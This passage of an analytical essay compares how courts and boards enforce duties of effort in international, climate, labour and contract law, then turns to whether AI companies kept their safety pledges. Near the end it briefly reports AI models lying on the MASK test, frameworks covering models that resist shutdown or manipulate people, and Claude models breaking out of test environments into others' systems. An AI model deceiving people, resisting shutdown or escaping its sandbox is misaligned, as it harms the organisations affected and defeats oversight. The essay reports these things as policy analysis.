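| Pulp Mills, 2010 | Inform, notify and negotiate before building | Breached | Declaration |
| Pulp Mills, 2010 | Take due care to prevent pollution | No breach proved | None |
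| North Macedonia v. Greece, 2011 | Negotiate over the name | No breach proved | None |
| North Macedonia v. Greece, 2011 | Not object to membership of organisations | Breached | Declaration |

In these cases, a state lost when it had done nothing, skipped a required step or committed a forbidden act. No judge found a breach by a government that took part in talks and could show some movement in its position. A claim under Article VI would therefore be strongest against a nuclear power that refused all negotiations, and much weaker against one that had made a poor proposal. Even a successful claim would probably produce only a declaration that the state had breached its obligation.

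### When loose words create no duty at all

Serbia, Uruguay and Greece were all bound by treaties. Governments also make promises in speeches and communiqués, and the ICJ has had to decide when these create a legal duty.

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to appear, but during 1974 its president and ministers said publicly that it would move its testing underground after that summer's tests. The court held by nine votes to six that these statements legally bound France. No other state had to accept the promise or give anything in return. It was enough that France had spoken publicly, to the world at large, and had intended to be bound, because other states were then entitled to rely on its word.

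Since France had promised to stop, the court concluded that there was nothing left to decide and never ruled on whether the tests were lawful. This conveniently let the court avoid a difficult case, and the evidence that France meant to accept a legal duty was thin. But the promise was exact. France had named an activity that it alone controlled and said when it would end. France did stop testing in the atmosphere. When it resumed underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the court to reopen the case, and the judges refused because the French promise had covered only atmospheric tests.

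Bolivia relied on a much longer record and lost. It had lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879, and a 1904 treaty confirmed the loss. For decades afterwards, Chilean governments said they were willing to discuss giving Bolivia access to the sea. In diplomatic notes of 1950, Chile declared itself open to formal negotiations, and in the mid-1970s the two presidents held serious talks. Bolivia argued that these exchanges, separately or together, obliged Chile to negotiate. In 2018 the ICJ disagreed by twelve votes to three. The judges held that states can bind themselves to negotiate, but their words must show that they intended to. Saying that one is willing to talk does not amount to a promise to do so, and the judges found that Chile's many statements did not amount to one even when taken together.

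Both rulings depended on the intention behind a government's statements and how precise they were, not on how often it repeated them. France's few statements described a definite change in its own conduct, while Chile's many statements described an attitude. The French ruling also had the advantage of being easy for France to comply with, since it only held the government to what it said it was going to do anyway.

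Article VI of the NPT passes this test easily, but not every warm phrase in a review conference document would.

### The Paris Agreement's duties of effort

Climate law is the closest parallel to disarmament. No country can stop global warming by itself, cuts are costly, and each government would prefer others to go first. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments jointly aim to hold warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country chooses its own emissions target, called a nationally determined contribution.

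The Paris Agreement combines firm procedural duties with soft substantive ones. Each party must submit a target every five years, and one that submits nothing is plainly in breach. Each party must also "pursue domestic mitigation measures" with the aim of achieving its target, which is a duty to try. The agreement says each new target "will" go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". Many governments argued that this left the content of a target to them. The agreement's compliance committee cannot punish anyone. A party can be taken to the ICJ only if it has consented, which few have done for climate disputes.

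### How the ICJ narrowed the freedom to choose

In 2023, after a campaign led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do to protect the climate and what follows if they fail. The court answered in July 2025 with an advisory opinion. The American Society of International Law noted that it was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the court's history.

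The judges first rejected the idea that a duty to try is a lesser kind of law. A state under such a duty acts unlawfully if it "fails to use all means at its disposal" to reach the goal.

The judges said that due diligence requires a state to take appropriate measures in light of current science, assess risks, consult other states, and regulate private companies and enforce the rules against them. The standard rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm, and also depends on the state's means and past emissions. The judges called the standard for climate change "stringent" because the science is settled and the danger is grave.

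In the most contested part of the opinion, the judges held that governments have limited freedom to set their own targets. Each new target must be more demanding than the last, and each party must do its utmost to make it as ambitious as it can. Together, the targets must be capable of keeping warming to 1.5°C. The court reasoned that the agreement's detailed rules on reporting and transparency would be "meaningless" if governments could choose any target they liked. It also read "will" as a requirement, although the drafters had used "shall" elsewhere. Governments need only make their best efforts to meet a target, but the measures they adopt must be reasonably capable of achieving it.

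The Paris Agreement sets 2°C as the main limit and 1.5°C as a further effort. At conferences in 2021 and 2023 the parties resolved to pursue 1.5°C, and the judges used that figure because they treated these decisions as agreements on how to interpret the treaty. This strengthens the case for treating the 2000 review conference's statement that all parties are "committed under Article VI" to eliminating nuclear weapons as an interpretation of the NPT. The case for treating the thirteen practical steps the same way is much weaker, because the climate decisions restated a goal already in the agreement, while many of the steps added measures that Article VI never mentions.

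Two other findings weaken defences that nuclear powers have used. The court held that a state may be responsible for its own share of a harm that many states cause, and that a claimant can sue one of them without suing the rest. It also held that, because the climate is a common concern, any party to the Paris Agreement can complain of another's breach, even if it has suffered no special damage. A state that has suffered no such damage may ask for the breach to stop but cannot claim compensation for itself. However, cutting emissions, unlike negotiating, does not require other states to take part, so a judge can assess a state's effort without hearing from them.

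The judges listed factors for comparing countries' targets, including past emissions and level of development, but gave no formula for working out each country's share. Suppose that the world needs to cut emissions by 43% from 2019 levels by 2030, the figure the parties themselves have endorsed, and that the national targets add up to a 20% cut. Together the targets fall short, but every government can say that its own share is fair and that somebody else is to blame. The judges did say that a "competent court" could order a state with an inadequate target to adopt a better one, but an international court is competent only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction.

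### Courts that judged a government's effort

Some courts whose jurisdiction governments could not refuse had already done what the ICJ described. Urgenda, a Dutch environmental group, sued the Netherlands over its 2020 target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Dutch governments had aimed for a 30% cut from 1990 levels before weakening the target. In 2015 a district court ordered a cut of at least 25%. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019, basing its decision on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

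The judges took the 25% from UN climate scientists, who had reported that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25% to 40% by 2020. Governments, including the Dutch, had repeatedly acknowledged that range. By ordering the lowest cut in it, the judges could say they were enforcing the least that a reasonable government in that position would do, and could leave ministers to choose how to achieve it.

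The Urgenda ruling seems to have changed behaviour. The government made the owner of the Hemweg coal power station in Amsterdam close it at the end of 2019, years ahead of schedule. Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25.5% below the 1990 level, but the pandemic and a mild winter helped, and in 2021 emissions rose back above the limit. The early closure is therefore better evidence of the ruling's effect than the emissions total, since it was costly and ministers openly gave the ruling as a reason.

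A 2024 ruling by the European Court of Human Rights has been less well received. KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women, argued that Switzerland's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. The court ruled by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. Switzerland had missed its own 2020 target and had not set a carbon budget or an equivalent national limit on its remaining emissions. The judges gave governments little freedom over whether to have adequate targets but a great deal over how to meet them. They did not set an emissions figure, and they left a committee of European governments to supervise compliance. Within two months both chambers of the Swiss parliament had adopted declarations that Switzerland was already doing enough, and in August the government broadly agreed.

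This response was probably easier because the Swiss ruling set no number. A national government also finds it harder to defy its own supreme court than a court in Strasbourg, and Dutch judges had ruled against their government three times before it ran out of appeals.

### What has followed the 2025 opinion

Governments have endorsed the opinion more readily than they have acted on it. In May 2026 the UN General Assembly welcomed it by 141 votes to eight, with 28 abstentions (allAfrica, 2026). Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against, a group that includes the three largest oil producers. The resolution described the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law" and called on all states to comply with it (Le Moli, 2026, *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability*). As with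 disarmament resolutions, voting in favour requires little of a government.

The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, which ended its duty to submit targets. But the ICJ held that states also have a duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the climate, and a country cannot withdraw from that duty by giving notice. The United States has not agreed to let any international court judge whether it is complying.

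The opinion's supporters expect it to work mainly through other lawsuits. The International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* describes the May resolution as a touchstone for future climate litigation, and the law-of-the-sea tribunal and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights have issued similar advisory opinions. National judges can order more than the ICJ usually does. *The legal fight to declare Kenya's climate crisis a national disaster* (Maina, 2026) reports that in January a Kenyan court found that the government had failed to act for residents displaced by flooding around Lake Naivasha. The court ordered emergency funding, resettlement and options for compensation, and kept the power to supervise compliance. But the case was about flood protection rather than emissions, and Maina does not link it to the ICJ opinion, so it is not evidence of the opinion's influence.

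Others doubt that the opinion will change much. The law firm CMS's *Climate Obligations at a Crossroads* records the view that it may make little difference because international law is hard to enforce. In October 2026, Resilience published a commentary on why nothing has changed, *The world's highest court ruled in favor of climate and environmental protections*. The sceptics' best evidence is emissions. The UN Environment Programme put the world's greenhouse gas emissions at a record 57.7 billion tonnes in 2024, nine years after governments adopted the Paris Agreement. To stay on course for 1.5°C, emissions would have to be 43% below their 2019 level by 2030.

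Those figures are little evidence of the opinion's effect, because it came out after them and has had little time to affect power stations or laws. They are a fairer test of the Paris Agreement, although emissions might have risen faster without it. The same UN agency estimated in 2025 that warming this century would reach 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments carried out their targets in full, and 2.8°C under the policies already in place. Projections before the agreement were 3 to 3.5°C. Cheaper solar and wind power account for some of the improvement, and nobody has cleanly separated their effect from the agreement's.

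## What do labour and contract law show about enforcing a duty to try?

International courts can judge a duty to try only if the states involved have consented, whereas companies can rarely opt out of enforcement at home. Since 1935 a public agency in the United States has enforced good-faith bargaining between employers and unions, and ordinary courts regularly hear claims that a company broke a contractual promise to do its best. Judges in these fields have had far more practice than international judges at deciding what trying requires and what remedy to order when someone has not tried.

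### A duty to bargain but not to agree

American employers must bargain with a union once most of the workers in a plant or other unit have chosen it, and the union owes the employer the same duty. The National Labor Relations Act requires both sides to "meet at reasonable times and confer in good faith" over wages, hours and working conditions, and to put any agreement in writing if either side asks. In 1947 Congress added that neither side has to accept a proposal or make a concession. The U.S. Supreme Court's *H. K. Porter Co. v. NLRB* (1970) traces this addition to a House committee's complaint that the agency enforcing the act was "setting itself up as the judge" of what employers must concede. The American duty is therefore expressly an obligation of conduct, a point lawyers still dispute about Article VI.

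That agency is the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). A union that thinks an employer has broken the duty files a charge with it. The Board's general counsel acts as prosecutor and decides whether to pursue the case. If so, an official hears witnesses and reports to the Board, whose orders the federal appeals courts can enforce or overturn.

Some conduct breaks the duty almost automatically. NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative* lists refusing to meet at reasonable times, withholding relevant information the union has requested, and bypassing the union to deal directly with employees. The list has much in common with the signs of bad faith that international arbitrators use. The NLRB also forbids "surface" bargaining, attending meetings with no intention of reaching a deal, but allows an employer to "bargain hard" if it honestly seeks one. An employer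 doing either may reject every proposal, so the Board has to infer the employer's intent from the rest of its behaviour.

### General Electric's firm offer

The best-known attempt to do this concerned General Electric (GE), which lost a crippling strike in 1946 and then changed how it dealt with unions. Its vice-president Lemuel Boulware thought the company should sell its employment terms the way it sold refrigerators. GE researched what workers wanted, put together one "fair, firm offer", and promoted it to employees in a vast publicity campaign. It said it would change the offer if the union pointed out facts it had missed, but not merely because the union disagreed.

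The Second Circuit's *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company* (1969) describes GE's 1960 negotiations with a union representing about 70,000 of its workers. GE called the union's demands "astronomical" but would not say what they cost, repeating that it talked about the "level of benefits". When asked how many employees one of GE's own proposals would have helped, its chief negotiator answered, "Somewhere between zero and 100 per cent." Days before the old contract expired, the union proposed that GE move some of the money it had offered for wages to unemployment benefits, at no extra cost to the company. The negotiator refused, saying that "we would look ridiculous" to change the offer so late. The union went on strike, gave in after three weeks, and signed.

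In *General Electric Company* (1964), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that GE had bargained in bad faith. It found that GE had withheld information, tried to deal separately with local branches of the union, and presented an insurance plan on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Besides these specific violations, it faulted the company's "overall approach to and conduct of bargaining". An appeals court upheld the ruling even though GE and the union had reached an agreement. In the court's view, GE had combined a fixed offer with so much publicity about its firmness that it could no longer change its own position.

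GE had a reasonable defence. Congress had said that neither side must make a concession, and a company that starts with its best offer may be more honest than one that starts low and haggles. Judge Henry Friendly dissented from the finding about GE's overall conduct, and that finding is hard to turn into a rule that an employer could follow. But GE's refusal of a swap that would have cost nothing is good evidence against it, because its negotiator's reason had nothing to do with the merits of the proposal.

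The ruling came almost ten years after the talks, and GE and the union had negotiated two more contracts in the meantime.

### What the Board cannot order

Workers at H. K. Porter's plant in Danville, Virginia, chose the United Steelworkers as their union in 1961. The union wanted the company to deduct members' dues from their pay and pass them on, an arrangement called a checkoff. Porter refused, saying it was "not going to aid and comfort the union". It already deducted money for insurance and charities, and ran a checkoff at some of its other plants, so it had little basis for objecting on grounds of principle or inconvenience. The National Labor Relations Board found that Porter was refusing solely to prevent any contract, and in 1966 an appeals court upheld an order to bargain in good faith over the checkoff.

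Porter then offered to discuss other ways of collecting dues, and a Board official concluded that it had complied, though the union still had no checkoff. The appeals court had already observed, in *United Steelworkers of America v. National Labor Relations Board* (1966), that a series of orders repeating the words of the statute was "not the answer" to an employer that kept refusing. In 1968 the Board ordered Porter to grant the checkoff. Both sides agreed that the Board had never before imposed a contract term in the act's 35-year history.

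The Supreme Court overturned the order by four votes to two. Justice Hugo Black accepted that the Board could make the parties negotiate, but held that it could not make either of them agree to anything. The act did not let the Board treat a refusal to agree as sufficient proof of bad faith, so he thought it would be strange if the act let the Board compel agreement in the same dispute. The two dissenters would have allowed the order in the rare case where an employer had no business or bargaining reason for its refusal, but an employer could have avoided this exception by giving a better reason. Black conceded that the Board's powers might be too weak, but said that it was for Congress to strengthen them.

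Porter still faced an order to bargain, and could have been held in contempt of court for defying it. Later in 1970 the Board decided that it also lacked the power to make employers pay the wages workers would probably have earned under a contract. An employer that bargains in bad faith therefore usually risks little more than an order to start bargaining properly. In serious cases the Board has also required a timetable for meetings, progress reports or repayment of the union's negotiating costs. In February 2025 its acting general counsel withdrew Biden-era instructions to seek the fullest remedies available. The Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because President Trump had dismissed a member, leaving it without a quorum. The Senate confirmed two new members that December.

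### How long new unions wait

Unions and employers don't have to tell the government when they sign a first contract, so the figures come from private databases. Bloomberg Law's *What the ‘First Contract’ Metric Reveals—and Conceals* (2026) gives the average wait for a first contract as 463 days, almost the same as the 465 it calculated in 2022. Barnes & Thornburg's *How long does it take to bargain a union contract* reports a slightly earlier average of 461 days, based on 553 first contracts signed between 2005 and 2025. Glenn Spencer, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that a few very long negotiations inflate the average. He prefers the median of about 374 days, and argues that a first contract takes time because the two sides have never negotiated before.

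He is right about the arithmetic, but the average and the median both count only the unions that got a contract and leave out those that gave up or are still waiting. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to unions, cites a study in which 43% had no contract after two years. The same study found longer delays where employers had broken labour law. That does not prove that the violations caused the delays, since an employer determined to avoid a contract is likely to both break the law and stall. More than four years after the first Starbucks stores voted for a union, workers there still had no contract, according to the institute's *U.S. House could soon pass legislation making it easier for workers* (June 2026).

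Critics of the duty to bargain say that it gets employers to meet and exchange proposals without trying to reach an agreement. An employer that never intends to sign can send a lawyer to a meeting every few weeks, answer requests for information just before the delay becomes unlawful, and reject each proposal for a plausible reason. Porter lost on the question of bad faith because its negotiators were frank about their motive, and a better-advised company would have concealed it. The critics are largely right about such employers, since the Board cannot easily catch them and cannot impose a contract when it does.

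The duty's effect on everyone else is harder to judge. If 43% of new unions have no contract after two years, most do have one, but some of those employers would have negotiated anyway and others agreed because of strikes or the threat of them. The duty probably helps unions most in getting information. GE would not say how many workers had 20 years' service until after the strike, and an employer that withheld such information today would commit a violation that the Board could prove without having to establish the employer's intent.

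Congress has been considering the step that Black left to it. The Faster Labor Contracts Act would set a timetable for first contracts that leads from bargaining to mediation and, if that fails, to binding arbitration. An employer could still refuse every proposal, but stalling would no longer prevent a contract because an arbitrator would set the terms. By mid-June 2026 the House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate had yet to decide. Supporters want the bill, and employers' groups oppose it, largely because it would replace a duty to try with a near-guarantee of a contract.

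### Promises of best efforts

Companies put a duty to try in their contracts when success depends on something outside their control, such as a regulator's approval or a factory not yet built. The usual wording is "best efforts" or "reasonable efforts", with many variations. English courts treat a promise of best endeavours as more demanding than one of reasonable endeavours. Delaware's courts, which hear many American merger disputes, have tended to read the different phrases as requiring much the same thing, namely all reasonable steps towards the goal.

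Courts can also award damages for a lack of effort. In 1972 the brewer Falstaff bought the Ballantine beer brands, agreeing to pay a royalty on each barrel and to use its best efforts to keep sales high. A new owner of Falstaff later cut Ballantine's advertising budget from about $1 million a year to $115,000, and sales collapsed. In 1979 the Second Circuit held that Falstaff did not have to bankrupt itself for Ballantine, but could not put its own profits first and let the brand decline. The trial judge had estimated the lost royalties from the sales of two comparable beers over the same period. Bosnia could not offer the International Court of Justice such a comparison, and recovered no money for Serbia's failure to try to prevent genocide.

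### The vaccine contract

On 27 August 2020 the European Commission, acting for the EU's member states, ordered 300 million doses, at cost, of the Covid-19 vaccine that AstraZeneca was developing with Oxford University. Nobody yet knew whether the vaccine would work, and the European Commission's *Advance Purchase Agreement* (2020) required only "Best Reasonable Efforts" to make and deliver the doses. The law firm Browne Jacobson noted that lawyers often use such phrases as a compromise between "best" and "reasonable", but this contract defined its own standard of due diligence. AstraZeneca had to make the effort that a company of similar size and resources would make, given the urgent need to end a pandemic.

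The estimated schedule called for 120 million doses by the end of March 2021. AstraZeneca delivered about 30 million. The Commission sued in the Brussels court named in the contract and asked for 120 million doses in total by the end of June and all 300 million by the end of September. At a hearing in May, AstraZeneca's lawyer argued that the company had never been obliged to deliver the full amount, only to make its best reasonable efforts, according to the German broadcaster DW.

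Belgian law governed the contract, so the Commission had to prove that AstraZeneca had not made the promised effort, as the law firm Altius had explained in *Is AstraZeneca obliged to supply the EU with sufficient covid-19 vaccines?* That might have been very difficult if poor yields at a Belgian plant had been the only problem, since making a new vaccine on a huge scale often goes wrong. But the contract also required best reasonable efforts to use manufacturing sites in the EU, and for this purpose it counted Britain as part of the EU. AstraZeneca had kept the output of one British site, Oxford Biomedica, for the UK, with which it had signed a separate supply agreement in the same week. It argued that its British plants belonged to a separate supply chain.

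The judge rejected that argument on 18 June 2021. According to the European Commission's *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses to the EU* (2021), the contract named the Oxford site, and its yield was twice that of the others. The judge held that a "normally diligent and prudent" drug company in the same crisis would not have denied the EU its most productive site. AstraZeneca had also warranted in the contract that it had no conflicting obligations, and the judge found that it had apparently broken this warranty too. The Commission chose which passages to quote, and the ruling was provisional. A separate case on the merits was already under way (Maier-Lohmann, *EU v. AstraZeneca*, 2021).

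The judge ordered 50 million more doses in three instalments by 27 September, with a penalty of €10 for each missing dose, up to €500 million. The contract estimated the cost of all 300 million doses at €870 million, or €2.90 each, so the penalty for a missing dose was more than three times the revenue from delivering it. The Commission had asked for €10 per dose for every day of delay.

Both sides claimed victory. AstraZeneca (2021) noted that the order required 80.2 million doses in total, when the company had already supplied more than 70 million and expected to pass the target within days. It did so and paid no penalty, so the order can have had little effect on deliveries. The lawsuit itself may have had more, since the company delivered more than twice as many doses between April and June as in the first quarter. But its factories were also getting better at making the vaccine, and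 the available figures don't show how much of the increase was due to the lawsuit.

The two sides settled on 3 September, before any court had ruled on the merits. AstraZeneca agreed to deliver the remaining 200 million doses by the end of March 2022, nine months later than originally scheduled. According to the European Commission's *The EU and AstraZeneca agree on COVID-19 vaccine supply*, a "firm commitment" to deliver these doses replaced best reasonable efforts. The price of a late dose would fall by 10% after one month, 25% after two and 40% after three. The company could avoid the rebate only by proving that the delay was beyond its control, a burden of proof that had previously fallen on the Commission.

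AstraZeneca could accept firmer terms partly because by then it had a working vaccine and factories that could make it. The EU also needed the doses less, having fully vaccinated 70% of its adults that week. A duty to try had suited the contract in August 2020, when nobody could honestly promise delivery, but the parties had not included a firmer duty that would apply once the vaccine was approved.

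### How the accusers proved it

The most damaging evidence in these cases was usually what the same party had done elsewhere or earlier. Porter ran a checkoff of union dues at other plants. Before formal talks began, GE had readily supplied information and suggested substitutes when it lacked the exact figures, which undermined its later excuses. AstraZeneca was supplying Britain from a site that it said was not available to the EU. These comparisons made it hard for each company to argue that it could not have done more, and the judges did not have to decide in the abstract how much effort was enough.

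A specific clause attached to the open-ended promise also helped, by counting Britain as part of the EU. Without it, AstraZeneca's argument about separate supply chains would have been much stronger. The contract also gave the Commission access to manufacturing data and required the company to report regularly on whether it had secured its supplies. The Commission's lawyer still complained that the company's information had left the Commission unable to understand the delays until mid-March, but an outsider with no right to any data would have been in a far worse position.

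The accusers also had someone who could make the other side produce evidence. The NLRB can issue subpoenas, and its hearings in the GE case ran on and off for eighteen months, with witnesses from both sides, so the negotiators' exact words became part of the record. Belgian judges can also order a party to hand over documents.

But this sort of evidence depends on the accused having treated someone else better. If AstraZeneca had run every plant badly and left Britain as short of vaccine as the EU, the Commission would have needed to show what a comparable company would have achieved with a new vaccine in the same months, and few companies were attempting to make one.

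## Have AI companies kept their safety pledges?

AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023, but no equivalent of a labour board or a Brussels court enforces them. The record of older duties to try suggests that companies will take promised steps more readily than they deliver promised protection. The nuclear powers, for example, met their 1996 deadline for a test-ban treaty but left their "systematic and progressive efforts" on arsenals undefined. This is only a tendency, since Uruguay skipped steps it had agreed to take before building its pulp mills. Companies will probably also read vague words in their own favour, as AstraZeneca did when it argued that its best reasonable efforts did not extend to its British plants. And they will probably rewrite a pledge once it works against them, as Britain did with its consent to be sued at the ICJ.

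### Scoring the 2023 commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the Biden White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which would let a thief run it), and rewarding outsiders who found flaws. The companies also agreed to help people recognise AI-made sound and images, report publicly on what their models could do, research the risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

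The pledges covered fewer models than the list suggests. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September text only to models more powerful than the company's own best.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, drew 30 yes-or-no indicators word for word from the eight commitments and applied them to all 16 companies. A company got a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 cases and agreed on about three-quarters. They attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments.

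The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. One version of the paper gives this average as 22.9%, but the average cannot exceed 20.8%, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators.

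These scores measure disclosure, so a company that says nothing fails. A zero on weight security may mean that a company left its models exposed, or that it guarded them well without publishing how. Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they accept that full openness about security could itself weaken security. They answer that at least one company met each indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without harm. That is a fair criticism of the companies' openness, but the scores still don't show how good their security is.

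Some scores are too generous to the companies. The average for marking AI-made content was 92%, but half the companies made no sound or images and received full marks automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety charities, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting abuse.

The results on sharing information fit the prediction about steps and substance. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, but only seven belonged to one that demonstrably shared information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. But a study of public documents will tend to find this pattern whatever the companies do, because public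 documents show when a company joins a forum but not when it tightens access to a server.

The scores also don't show that the commitments changed anything. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September, though both groups had more than 15 months to publish their documents. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the early signers had less to change. The study has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed. Partly to fill this gap, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they did for each commitment.

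### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI also made a numerical pledge of its own. It set up a team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It gave the team four years and promised it 20% of "the compute we've secured to date", meaning the computing power OpenAI had bought or reserved by then.

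Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Days later Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for compute. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months and moved its members to other research groups.

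Once the team no longer existed, OpenAI could not easily argue that it still had until 2027 to supply the computing power. Outsiders could not check the promise, even though it specified a percentage, because OpenAI never published how much computing power it had or who was using it. They learned of the shortfall from people who had left the company.

### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

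In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of danger. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

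| When | Who published a safety framework |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| February 2025, the month of the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia; xAI in draft |
| August 2025 | xAI in full |

The evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in 2025, leaving eight of the 20 signers without one. Among the big American developers, only xAI was clearly late. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI's February draft was mostly placeholders.

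Of all the pledges in this period, this one is the most likely to have changed what companies did. Six companies published their documents in the month the pledge fell due, and it is hard to think of another reason for them to choose the same few weeks. But the pledge was easy to meet, because companies could set whatever thresholds they liked and the deadline covered only publishing the document, not carrying out what it required.

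### Arguing over what the rules cover

Once a company has a framework, it has to apply it to the models it wants to release. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and looks for violations, so the cases it publicises are not a fair sample. They are still useful because the companies' replies are on record.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity. The company's framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI conceded in its own safety report that its measures might not seem to meet the required standard. It said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own over long periods. Steven Adler, a former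 OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Even on OpenAI's reading, the requirement depended on an ability that the company said it had no robust way to measure.

Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations before the launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which is plausible but unproven. Whichever model it ran on, a gain of more than 50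 points seems material.

xAI's framework had a real number in it. Under its August 2025 version, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. It explained that the model was for writing code, so the limit did not apply. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%, just inside the limit.

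Precise wording therefore helped less than one might expect. The figure of 71.9 was clearly above the limit of 50, but xAI could still decide which models the limit covered. The AstraZeneca contract avoided this problem by naming its factories, and it let a judge settle the dispute. Each AI company instead decided for itself whether it had kept its pledge, after it had released the model.

### Rewriting the frameworks

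OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would already have raised the danger, so its own restraint would achieve less. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, check that this did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The revision also removed mass persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks, and OpenAI said it would deal with that through its rules for users.

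Google had added a similar caveat two months earlier, writing that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Like the nuclear powers' argument about disarmament, this lets each party wait for the others.

Some amendments loosened the rules, but in September 2025 Google added two dangers to its framework: models that manipulate people on a large scale and models that might resist their operators' attempts to shut them down.

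Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the strictest of these pledges, which makes it the most informative case. The policy tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. The protections used computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions. Anthropic had written the rule before it had the model, and it acted on uncertain test results. This comes close to showing that the promise affected its behaviour, although a careful company might have done the same without a policy.

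Eight days before that release, Anthropic also narrowed its security standard for this level, which no longer required protection against some insiders with access to the systems that handle model weights. It presented the change as minor. The timing suggests that full compliance would have been difficult or slow.

The larger rewrite came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy dropped the promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original, explained that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The new version replaced the pause with regular published reports on risk and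 a roadmap of safety goals.

Karnofsky's explanation is worth taking seriously. If a finding of danger would stop the whole company, the people doing the tests have a strong reason not to find it, which makes the tests less reliable. But that is also an argument for keeping the rule and having someone else do the tests. Kaplan's reason is simpler, and critics had predicted it. In July 2024 the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

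Anthropic never broke its promise to pause, because it amended the policy first. A list of broken pledges would therefore omit the episode, as would a scorecard that compares conduct with the current text. The Seoul commitments, which Anthropic also signed, are harder to amend and still include a promise not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so the Seoul promise can weaken without any change to its wording.

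### The accord of September 2026

President Trump and six companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026. That summer, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, according to Mascellino.

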